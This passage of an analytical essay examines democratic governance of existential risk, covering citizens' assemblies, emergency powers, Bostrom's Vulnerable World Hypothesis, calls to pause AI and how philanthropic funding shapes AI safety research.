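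The first two would give existing politicians better information. The other two would give someone the job of representing future generations, and it is hard to see who could hold that person to account. A member of parliament who misreads her constituents will hear from them and may lose her seat. But if one representative of the future were sure that our descendants would want a posthuman civilisation in space, and another that they would want a quiet rural life, both could serve a full term without objection from the people they represent, who do not exist yet.

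If today's voters or politicians can remove these representatives, the representatives have to please them. Israel's parliament, for example, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it lapse a few years later. If nobody can remove the representatives, they have power over living people without answering to anyone. Choosing them by lot would at least stop one school of thought from taking all the seats, and so avoid the fault that Cremer and Kemp find in existential risk research, but the members would still not know what future people want.

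Judging the representatives later, for example by letting an assembly set their pensions in thirty years' time, could work for decisions about forests or public debt. It works badly for extinction, because only survivors can judge. A representative who exposed humanity to a one in 100 chance of extinction would have a 99 per cent chance of being judged by people for whom everything had turned out well.

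A narrower mandate would ease the problem. A body that could only delay a law and demand an explanation would do less damage if it misjudged the future. It could also confine itself to human survival, a goal that had consistently high support in the seven-country survey and requires fewer guesses about what our descendants will value.

### Assemblies and consultations in practice

Deliberative assemblies have been tried in practice, though mostly on climate change. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that citizens who study an issue together often become more concerned and more willing to act, and give the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate as an example. The convention brought together 150 people, drawn by lot and balanced by age, sex, education and region, for a series of weekends from October 2019. The government asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels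 by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. They produced 149 proposals, including a law against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature.

President Macron had promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter". He rejected three of them immediately, and the climate law of 2021 included others only in weaker form. The members later met again and gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their proposals. The convention showed that ordinary people can produce a detailed programme on a technical subject, but also that a president can praise their work and adopt only the parts he prefers.

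Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had a clearer effect with less effort. Its chair and 99 members, recruited to reflect the electorate, spent two weekends on climate change in 2017 and made thirteen recommendations. Eighty per cent said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, which few politicians would have assumed. Parliament set up a special committee to consider the recommendations, which gave the assembly a route into parliament that did not depend on one politician's goodwill. The committee's report helped shape the government's 2019 climate plan, but public protests and European targets were pushing in the same direction, so nobody can say exactly how much the assembly changed.

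In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public input into technology, worked with OpenAI to hold what it called an "alignment assembly" on AI risk. About 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the national population, ranked their concerns about AI online. Unlike the members of the Irish assembly, they did not spend weekends questioning witnesses, so the exercise was closer to an opinion poll. In another project that year, the organisation and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, but it had set the question and remained free to decide what to do with the model. Neither exercise gave participants the power to delay or stop anything.

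### Participation without power

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) explain in *Power to the People?* why such exercises might do harm. Most of them worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, and they favour public participation in AI. But they draw on a long history of authorities who invited people to take part and kept control. In the 1920s, British colonial officials governed parts of Africa through local chiefs, which made foreign rule look like self-government. In the 1970s and 1980s, American companies involved office workers in designing new equipment, which improved the products and saved money but was very unlikely to give the workers more power.

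Birhane and colleagues quote Sherry Arnstein, who ranked forms of participation on a ladder from exploitative to empowering. She wrote that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". It also lets those in charge claim that they considered every side. Critics now call this "participation-washing". A company that consulted a thousand people about its chatbot can cite the consultation in answer to its critics, even if it would have released the same product without it.

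The objection also applies to existential risk researchers. If a research institute chose the question, picked the witnesses and then took the assembly's conclusions to a minister, the minister would hear the institute's advice with the added authority of the public. Cremer and Kemp object to a homogeneous group of experts trying to influence powerful people directly, and such an assembly would make that group more influential.

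One can test for token participation by asking who set the question, who chose the evidence, and whether the participants could have obtained a result that the organisers disliked. The French convention does fairly well on the last question because it embarrassed the president, though it could not make him act. The two AI exercises do poorly because the companies were free to ignore the answers.

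Giving an assembly the final decision would remove this weakness but create another. The public would not have elected its members and could not vote them out, so people could fairly ask why 150 strangers should decide which risks they face. Cremer and Kemp's two-stage process partly answers this objection, because the wider public would have to approve the assembly's recommendations. But most voters would not have heard the evidence, and Condorcet's theorem does not guarantee that they would correct the assembly's mistakes.

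## Whether efforts to prevent catastrophe could undermine democracy

Cremer and Kemp want citizens to approve the field's recommendations partly because they fear what governments might do without that check. People who believe extinction is near may accept mass surveillance, secret decisions or rule by decree, and later find these hard to undo. A lasting tyranny that began this way would itself be a catastrophe. Risk analysts call this kind of danger a "response risk", meaning harm caused by an attempt to prevent or reduce another harm.

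### Securitisation and the stomp reflex

"Securitisation" means treating an issue as a security threat, which moves it out of ordinary politics and makes exceptional measures easier to justify. For example, a government that treats an epidemic as a health problem has to argue with doctors and parliament about money, but if it treats it as an attack on the nation, soldiers and intelligence officers may take over some of the work, and critics may look disloyal.

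Cremer and Kemp think that some ways of securitising an issue are far more dangerous than others. They see a warning sign in the field's vocabulary, such as Ord's term "existential security". This is weak evidence, because the term describes a world in which existential risk is low, and vaccines and treaties could help bring that about, as could police.

Kemp calls the governmental reaction the "stomp reflex". Constitutions let leaders set aside some laws and checks in a crisis to protect the state and then return to normal. Leaders often use these powers to strengthen their own position instead, and the greater the fear, the more they can justify. In the early 1930s, for example, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law in the Dominican Republic after a hurricane and used the disaster to entrench a dictatorship that lasted three decades. Cremer and Kemp add that disaster researchers regard mass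 panic as largely a myth, while panic among leaders is a real danger.

Their main recent example is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They connect it with PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. PRISM rested mainly on a later law, but the government did use the Patriot Act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended that practice in 2015, so a democracy can reverse such measures, but Congress acted only after a leak and almost fourteen years after the Act was adopted.

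The Patriot Act is also a problem for the critics' own remedy, because elected legislators approved it, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate. Voters who would never sacrifice a billion lives for an intergalactic utopia might still accept a camera in every laboratory, or every home, if they had just lived through an engineered plague. Democracy protects people from a stomp reflex only if they have time to consider what they are giving up, and the Patriot Act became law only 45 days after the September 11 attacks.

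### Nuclear launch authority and secrecy

Cremer and Kemp call nuclear weapons the best empirical example of how governments respond to an existential threat. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and kill seventy million people within twenty-five minutes. The scholar Elaine Scarry calls this arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy". Cremer and Kemp say the growing stockpile and the threat of sudden war were used to justify it.

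The history fits this account only partly. Harry Truman reserved the decision to use atomic bombs for himself in August 1945, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when no other country had such weapons. He was taking control away from the armed forces, and many supporters of democracy would think an elected civilian the safer choice. The fear of sudden war came later, and with it the usual defence of the arrangement, that Congress cannot debate while missiles are in the air. That justifies letting a president retaliate quickly, but it does not justify the president's authority to start a nuclear war alone, when there would normally be time to consult others.

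The argument from speed also weakened over time. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that both superpowers had a fairly secure ability to strike back by the mid-1960s, partly because neither could find and destroy all of the other's submarines. A country whose submarines will survive an attack does not have to respond within minutes, but presidents kept their sole authority anyway. This supports Cremer and Kemp better than Nixon's boast does, because an exceptional power outlasted much of the reason for it.

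They also argue that nuclear secrecy weakened public control of the military and did little to stop the weapons from spreading. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Spies helped, but Bostrom reports that without them the Soviet project would have succeeded within another year or two. Secrecy may have done more to hold back smaller states and terrorists, but its effect is hard to separate from that of treaties and the difficulty of making plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

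The nuclear case is a flawed test of what happens when governments try to prevent extinction, because the United States concentrated power and kept secrets in order to build and use the weapons that created the danger. When governments tried to reduce that danger, they often used arms control. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, and neither government had to watch its ordinary citizens more closely. Fear of nuclear war therefore contributed both to the kind of response that worries the critics and to arms control, which they would probably welcome.

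### What emergency powers do in practice

Nine out of ten national constitutions now provide for emergencies, and 99 governments declared a state of emergency during the first wave of COVID-19, so researchers have far more cases to compare.

Cremer and Kemp cite research by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt as showing that more people died in natural disasters when leaders used more emergency provisions. *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) restates the result as more deaths where the constitution gives the executive more advantages in an emergency. The research measured the powers constitutions offered, not how many of them leaders used.

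The researchers compared disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on whether, in an emergency, it allowed the executive to dissolve parliament, suspend human rights, seize property or censor the press. They estimated how deaths varied with that score, after allowing for the number of people affected, the country's income, its form of government and several other factors. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link between the score and deaths. Declaring an emergency made no clear difference, although the researchers could not estimate its effect precisely.

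This last finding makes the study harder to interpret. If leaders caused deaths by abusing emergency powers, there should be more deaths where they had formally obtained those powers. Some leaders may act as though there were an emergency without declaring one, or countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may tend to be worse at disaster relief for other reasons. The study is useful because it gives no support to the usual justification for such powers, which is that leaders need them to save lives. It is much weaker evidence that the powers themselves cause deaths.

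Emergencies may also damage democracy. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, a democracy with a 2 per cent chance of eroding in a year without an emergency would have about a 3.2 per cent chance under one. A democracy already in trouble is more likely to have a leader who declares an emergency, so the emergency may not account for the whole difference.

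Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13 per cent) unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that during the pandemic unlawful emergencies were instead substantially more likely among democracies. Better rule of law went with a higher risk, and more permissive emergency provisions also raised the risk.

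That reversal matters because a pandemic is one of the dangers the field most fears, and established democracies did not reliably follow their own rules in a comparatively mild one. Following the rules is not guaranteed to protect democracy either. The German decree of February 1933 that suspended civil liberties and helped Hitler to power relied on an article of the Weimar constitution.

Overall, the evidence supports a moderate version of the stomp reflex. Emergency powers have often benefited the people who hold them, and broad powers do not seem to make disasters less deadly. But most emergencies do not end in dictatorship, and none of these studies concerns a government trying to prevent human extinction.

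### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Cremer and Kemp's main example of a dangerous remedy comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing a black one more by luck than by caution.

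His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which describes the present world, has three features:

- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes.
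- **Limited global governance.** Countries have no dependable way to solve shared problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue their own interests, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. In a population of about eight billion, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths, which is well short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thinks that even people who distrust surveillance might accept much more of it to avoid a disaster of that size. Someone with no interest in posthumans can therefore take the hypothesis seriously.

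He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to use weapons of mass destruction | Whichever side attacks first can destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons |
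| 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each have an incentive to do a little harm, and the total is devastating | The climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions cause 15 or 20°C of warming |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | People agree to use a technology they think safe, and they are wrong | A physics experiment sets off a reaction that destroys the planet |

Type 0 has a mild precedent. In 1954 American scientists expected a test bomb to yield about 6 megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind.

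Type 1 depends on large numbers. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. Among eight billion people, that is

8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 8,000

would-be attackers. If only 100,000 specialists could make the weapon, the expected number would be 0.1, so there would probably be none. How much each attacker can destroy also matters. Bostrom does not think that a small nuclear bomb which takes five semi-skilled people a year to build would quite make the world vulnerable, because most cities would probably survive. A pathogen that took the same effort and could kill billions after a single release would do so.

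This is why he considers such extreme surveillance. If police caught 99.9 per cent of the 8,000 attackers, eight would succeed. Humanity could survive the loss of eight cities, but even one release of the pathogen could devastate the world. Protecting against every possible invention of this kind would require nearly perfect policing.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, and establishing extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. He thinks the first two have only limited promise and that general protection would need far more policing and global governance. Policing suits the threat of a lone attacker, while global governance suits an arms race or a failure to cut emissions. Neither helps much when everybody involved has made the same honest mistake, as in Type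 0.

### Analysis or advocacy

Cremer and Kemp describe ubiquitous surveillance as Bostrom's "preferred solution". In their account, every citizen wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Officials, themselves watched by artificial intelligence, monitor the recordings and can send police or drones to stop a suspected attack.

Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, reads Bostrom differently, noting that he discusses many drawbacks of such a system and concedes that it may not be desirable overall. Bostrom also writes that he is not mainly trying to show that the hypothesis is true. He calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He suggests narrower measures against biological attacks, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA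 to order, so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine.

Cremer and Kemp reply that he treated the paper as more than a harmless thought experiment. He published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications and gave a TED talk that drew over 2.5 million views. In a popular article he co-wrote, he asked readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. They also recall that in 2002 he defended pre-emptive action against a country that insisted on developing a technology capable of causing extinction.

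The phrase "preferred solution" is unfair to Bostrom, who says he has not decided whether the problem exists. But the critics are right that the paper does more than describe a possibility. Bostrom states that in some scenarios the surveillance system would have to be in place before anyone invents the dangerous technology. A government that accepted this would have to build the system before it knew whether the world was vulnerable, so it could end up adopting the remedy even if the world was not.

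Whether to build such a system would depend on how likely it is to go wrong. On Caplan's guesses, described earlier, moving to a single world state would raise the chance of lasting totalitarianism within a thousand years from 0.1 to 25 per cent. Suppose that without this state a black ball has a 30 per cent chance of devastating civilisation in the same period, and that the state would halve that chance. It would then reduce one risk by 15 percentage points and increase the other by about 25. If the two outcomes are equally bad, creating the state would be the worse choice.

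Other guesses would reverse the answer. Bostrom's idea of global governance also includes reliable cooperation between separate states, which would probably carry less risk of tyranny. The calculation still shows that an argument for surveillance is incomplete without an estimate of the chance of tyranny.

Cremer and Kemp also find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. A defender could answer that no country has tried anything as thorough as a freedom tag, but the lack of testing makes the proposal a larger gamble. They also point out that the states and companies that create the greatest hazards often control the means of surveillance. This objection is strong when surveillance is meant to prevent a nuclear first strike, because the likely attacker would control the surveillance, but weaker when it is meant to stop a lone person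 with a pathogen.

### Halting dangerous technologies

If new technologies cause most of the danger, society could stop developing the most dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp ask why the field so rarely considers this option, and suspect the reason is "technological determinism", the view that technology follows a path that society can do little to change. Bostrom has proposed that if technological development does not stop, people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities. On a more sophisticated view, military and economic competition forces states to build whatever gives them a strong advantage.

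Cremer and Kemp reply that social choices have often shaped technology. Early in the Industrial Revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Factory owners adopted steam partly because they could put the engines in towns, where many poor people needed work. The example shows that people don't always adopt the better machine, but those owners were still competing for profit. It doesn't show that competitors would give up a technology they all expected to be decisive.

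Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification as an example of restraint. The United States had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines, and they believe the convention curtailed further research. Besides the technical obstacles a forum commenter pointed out, the convention's scope makes it a poor model for a moratorium. It prohibits military and other hostile uses that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, but permits peaceful ones, and several countries still seed clouds to produce rain. The treaty is a better precedent for a ban on using AI in certain weapons than for a ban on building advanced AI.

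A moratorium in biology fits their argument more closely. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been harmed, but the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone some of the experiments until scientists had discussed the danger. Sundaram reports that, as far as anyone can tell, researchers complied. In 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. They continued to defer the most dangerous work, and their recommendations became the basis for much of the regulation that followed.

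Sundaram uses the case to argue that governance includes much more than laws and police. Training, professional norms and funders' decisions also steer research. But Asilomar was not very democratic. Apart from the biologists, there were a few journalists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. A voluntary pause also suits some of Bostrom's types better than others. It works well when researchers all want to avoid an accident, but it would not stop someone who wanted to cause a disaster. It may also fail among companies or armies that each expect to gain by continuing.

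Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development because it would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and because he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp call this a trap in which humanity must either develop technologies so dangerous that they require ubiquitous surveillance, or stop and lose its potential. They describe the trap as peculiar to the techno-utopian approach. The claim that stagnation would be a catastrophe is peculiar to that approach, but someone who cares only about people alive today could also fear cheap weapons of mass destruction and doubt that a ban would hold.

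The easiest way out of the trap is to ban particular technologies and let development of others continue. Bostrom's objection to halting all technology does not apply to such a ban, but his worries about enforcement do.

### Differential technological development

Many researchers in the field prefer "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Suppose that a tool for designing pathogens will be available in 20 years and a reliable defence in 25, and that in each year between them there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is

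1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 9.6 per cent.

If a government brings the defence forward by three years, people are exposed for two years and the risk falls to about 4 per cent. If it brings the defence forward by five years, people are not exposed at all.

A single country can begin this strategy alone. A government that pays for better vaccines makes people safer even if no other government helps, whereas a ban may fail if one capable country refuses to join. Researchers and companies also have less reason to resist a subsidy than a ban. Unlike a permanent ban, the strategy would still allow people to use a risky technology once they know how to control it.

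Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone can tell, years or decades in advance, which technologies will be protective. Bostrom's account of the Cold War shows how difficult this can be. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles made a surprise attack less attractive, despite seeming dangerous, because the victim could strike back. Hardened underground silos seem defensive, but enough of them could hold an arsenal capable of destroying the other side's missiles, making a crisis more dangerous. In a post introducing their paper, Cremer and Kemp also complained that the field had adopted differential development on almost no peer-reviewed research, while reviewers demanded far more evidence for democracy.

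They also doubt that governments would find it easier to adjust the speed of many linked technologies than to ban a few. Fine adjustments across the whole world probably are harder than a simple ban, but the contrast is less sharp than they suggest. In the example above, a five-year moratorium on the design tool closes the gap just as well as a defence that arrives five years early. A moratorium is therefore one way to carry out differential development, provided that somebody uses the time to build the defence. The two sides still disagree about how often slowing a technology should mean stopping it outright, and whether the stop should be permanent.

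### Watching people or watching machines

A ban can lead to the same surveillance that worries the critics. In Bostrom's story of "easy nukes", the American government first tries to ban research in nuclear physics. It closes university departments but cannot explain why without giving the secret away. The dismissed physicists start guessing, and some work it out. After a few cities have been destroyed, the government tries to remove the materials instead by confiscating glass and batteries. It creates a police state to enforce this ban, with raids, paid informers, constant digital monitoring and harsh punishments.

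The story depends on every house having the ingredients. Real nuclear weapons need fissile material that is hard to make, so inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of facilities. How intrusive a ban is therefore depends largely on how many people could break it. A strict rule covering a million garages would affect people's private lives in a way that one covering ten large plants need not.

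Training the most capable AI systems currently takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, so governments could check a limit on training by monitoring chip sales, electricity use and a few companies. If better methods later allowed someone to build an equally dangerous system on a few ordinary computers, enforcement would have to reach many more people. This is an argument for acting early, while enforcement affects mainly companies. But an early ban might also have to last longer, and the people who enforced it would also need oversight. If a government exempted its own laboratories, it would gain exclusive control of the most powerful systems, which could make it easier to seize power using AI.

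### Calls to halt or slow AI

In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that AI moratoria were neglected, but this is no longer true of the wider debate. The Future of Life Institute had earlier called for a six-month pause, and in October 2025 its *Statement on Superintelligence* went further, calling for a ban on developing AI that could outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

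The second condition comes close to what the critics wanted, because the public could keep the prohibition in place by withholding its support. But the statement is very short and does not set out a procedure. Governments would presumably have to impose the ban and decide when both conditions had been met. They might measure public buy-in through an opinion poll, an election, a referendum or a deliberative assembly, and these could produce different results. The signatories also did not say which public they meant. If Americans approved and Indians did not, a company in California might claim to have the necessary buy-in, even though the risk would be worldwide.

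Calls in 2026 put more emphasis on pace. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

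Under the first two steps, companies would make most of the decisions, with outsiders checking their work. Governments would presumably lead the third. None of the steps is a public vote or a citizens' assembly, so ordinary people would have to rely mainly on their governments to represent them. Evaluators could still be useful to the public if they were free to publish their findings. If they could neither publish nor delay a release, they would be well informed but powerless, like participants in a token consultation. Coordination between companies is quicker to arrange than a treaty and requires no surveillance of citizens. But it would leave a matter that affects everyone to a few executives, and an agreement among competitors to slow down could protect them from new rivals.

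A legislature could turn either kind of proposal into law and still guard against the stomp reflex. It could give inspectors access to data centres but no power over speech, protest or the press, and subject government laboratories to the same limits as private ones. It would also have to decide whether the law lapses or continues if nobody acts. Emergency laws are safer for democracy when they expire unless elected representatives renew them. But a ban on superintelligence with such a rule could lapse because parliament was deadlocked, without the scientific consensus or public support that the 2025 statement requires.

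## How funding shapes research and criticism

Outside evaluators are independent of an AI company only if somebody else pays them. In existential risk research, the payer is usually one of a few very rich donors, some of whom have invested in AI companies. Cremer and Kemp believe that the donors' money affects what researchers study and what they dare to publish. It would be odd if the money had no effect, but the size of the effect is hard to measure.

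### Who paid in 2021 and who pays now

Cremer and Kemp listed the field's main donors in a note to their 2021 paper. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million and also donated to the Future of Humanity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, who made his money as an engineer at Skype, co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked. Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, supported a $25 million programme on AI safety.

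The largest donor on the list was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had given the Future of Humanity Institute over $14 million and had spent $55 million to set up a think tank on security and emerging technology. By December 2021 it had granted $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks. About 59 per cent of this money went to AI, though Cremer and Kemp point out that some of the AI grants were unrelated to existential risk.

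Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including malaria and farm animals. More than $200 million of this came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Technical AI safety research received $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. That is at most 16 per cent of the organisation's giving, but this figure excludes AI policy and training new researchers.

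*AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, uses a broader definition. Its compiler worked from public information and calls many of the figures best guesses. These are the largest funders on its list, plus Schmidt Sciences, counting only their giving to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
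| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |

The funders in the digest together gave about $550 million in 2025, and a little under three quarters of it came from Coefficient Giving. Some money appears twice in that total because funders also give to one another. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, Coefficient's share will fall to about 56 per cent of $1.8 billion. But the forecasts are shaky, because the one for Longview doubles the figure for the first half of the year, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March that its giving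 to AI might not increase dramatically in 2026.

The digest leaves out governments and AI companies, which pay for similar work. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute launched a £15 million research grant programme in 2025 with Anthropic among its backers, so public and company money can be hard to separate. OpenAI offered $10 million in outside grants in 2023 for research on controlling superhuman AI. The companies probably spend much more on their own safety staff, but they do not publish comparable totals. Coefficient's three quarters is therefore a share of philanthropy for AI safety, and its share of all spending in the field must be smaller.

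These sums also don't measure funding for existential risk research, because "AI safety" includes engineers who test chatbots, courses for newcomers, lobbying and journalism. In 2025, for example, Tallinn's fund recommended $783,000 for a centre that supports journalism about AI and $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which builds that movement. A scholar of nuclear winter may receive none of the $550 million.

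### Which topics get grants

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the clearest breakdown by topic and lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. Twelve evaluators assessed the applications. Tallinn, the only donor, decided how much to defer to each and could adjust the final amounts.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 recipients by their work in the previous two years. Because some had worked on two causes, it averaged a minimum and a maximum figure for each cause. AI received about 86 per cent of the money (range 82 to 89 per cent), biosecurity about 7 per cent, and all other global catastrophic risks together about half of 1 per cent. It listed $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how people could eat after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter, and just over $2 million for the AI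 Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI.

Tallinn's priorities evidently affect who gets his money, but it is harder to tell whether they change what researchers want to study. According to the breakdown, many earlier recipients had moved into AI within the last year or two, and the fund seemed to have previously supported more work on nuclear war and general resilience. A research group might move into AI because it needs the grant, or because a few months with the latest models changed its members' minds about the danger. Progress in AI would push donors and researchers in the same direction even if neither influenced the other.

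Coefficient Giving's funding in 2025 offers a way to separate the effect of money from that of general enthusiasm for AI safety. Early that year it published a detailed list of research directions in technical AI safety that it wanted to fund, and its spending on the subject more than tripled. Someone could count papers on the listed topics and on similar topics that Coefficient left out, before and after the list appeared. Suppose that papers on the listed topics rose from 50 to 120 a year and papers on the others rose from 50 to 80. General enthusiasm would account for about 30 of the 70 extra papers on the listed topics, and the money could account for the other 40. The comparison would not isolate the effect of funding if Coefficient had chosen topics that were about to grow anyway.

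Berger himself warns of a "strategic funder" trap, in which a donor thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. A donor that publishes a list of topics risks falling into this trap, although researchers often like to know what a funder wants.

Cremer and Kemp also thought that the techno-utopian outlook appealed to key funders. They cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, whose essays argue that this could be the most important century in history. The 2025 grants from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund fit this claim only loosely. Bostrom's new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, was listed for just $60,000, and the AI & Democracy Foundation for $195,000. But the fund's plan for 2026 includes a transhumanist cause. It expected to give away $20 million to $40 million, and *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application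 Announcement* set aside $2 million to $4 million of that for "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment", the same amount as for climate change.

The fund has also tried to bring in other values. In 2025 it ran separate panels on freedom and fairness beside its main one, and expected each to recommend $2 million to $4 million. The freedom panel recommended $13.99 million and the fairness panel $1.8 million, or 5 per cent of the total. Perhaps the fairness evaluators found fewer applicants they liked, or perhaps Tallinn deferred to them less. Applications aimed at fairness did much better, with $14.3 million between them, so the fund did support work on the subject, but the people it had recruited to judge fairness had little influence over the money.

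### Who gets trained and hired

A donor can influence a young field more by paying for training than by choosing which papers to support. In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which prepares people for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. Coefficient Giving reports that MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. MATS says that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and Berger thinks they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. He also disclosed that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager.

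The 80 per cent is a share of alumni, so it doesn't measure how far one donor's early choice shaped the profession. That would require the share of all safety staff who came through MATS. Many alumni would have entered the field anyway, since people who apply to such a programme are already interested. A fairer test would compare the later careers of applicants who only just got in with those of applicants who only just missed. If 80 in 100 of the first group ended up in AI safety and 65 in 100 of the second, the programme would have changed the careers of about 15 in 100 of the first group. Asking both groups to rank the dangers before and after the programme would show whether it changed their opinions too.

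In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine four settings where members of the field meet and produce knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other in these settings. Someone who discovers AI safety on a forum can get career advice from the same community, win a prize judged by its members, and later work on questions the community considers important.

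Ahmed and colleagues explain how an outlook could spread without a donor ever rejecting a critic. But theirs is an interpretive study of one community with no comparison group, so it cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. Economists also train their successors, judge one another for prizes and share assumptions that outsiders find strange. The study also cannot show how much of the agreement in AI safety comes from money and how much from people with similar convictions seeking one another out.

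AI companies compete with philanthropic funders for the same people. Berger complains that some candidates for grantmaking jobs could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a company, and think that work would do about as much good. So a philanthropist who trains a hundred researchers may be training many of them for Anthropic or OpenAI, where they will find it harder to criticise the industry in public.

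### What researchers avoid saying

When Cremer and Kemp released *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, they described how hard it had been to publish. The released text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and Cremer and Kemp had sought out about half of these reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. They wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors because of the paper.

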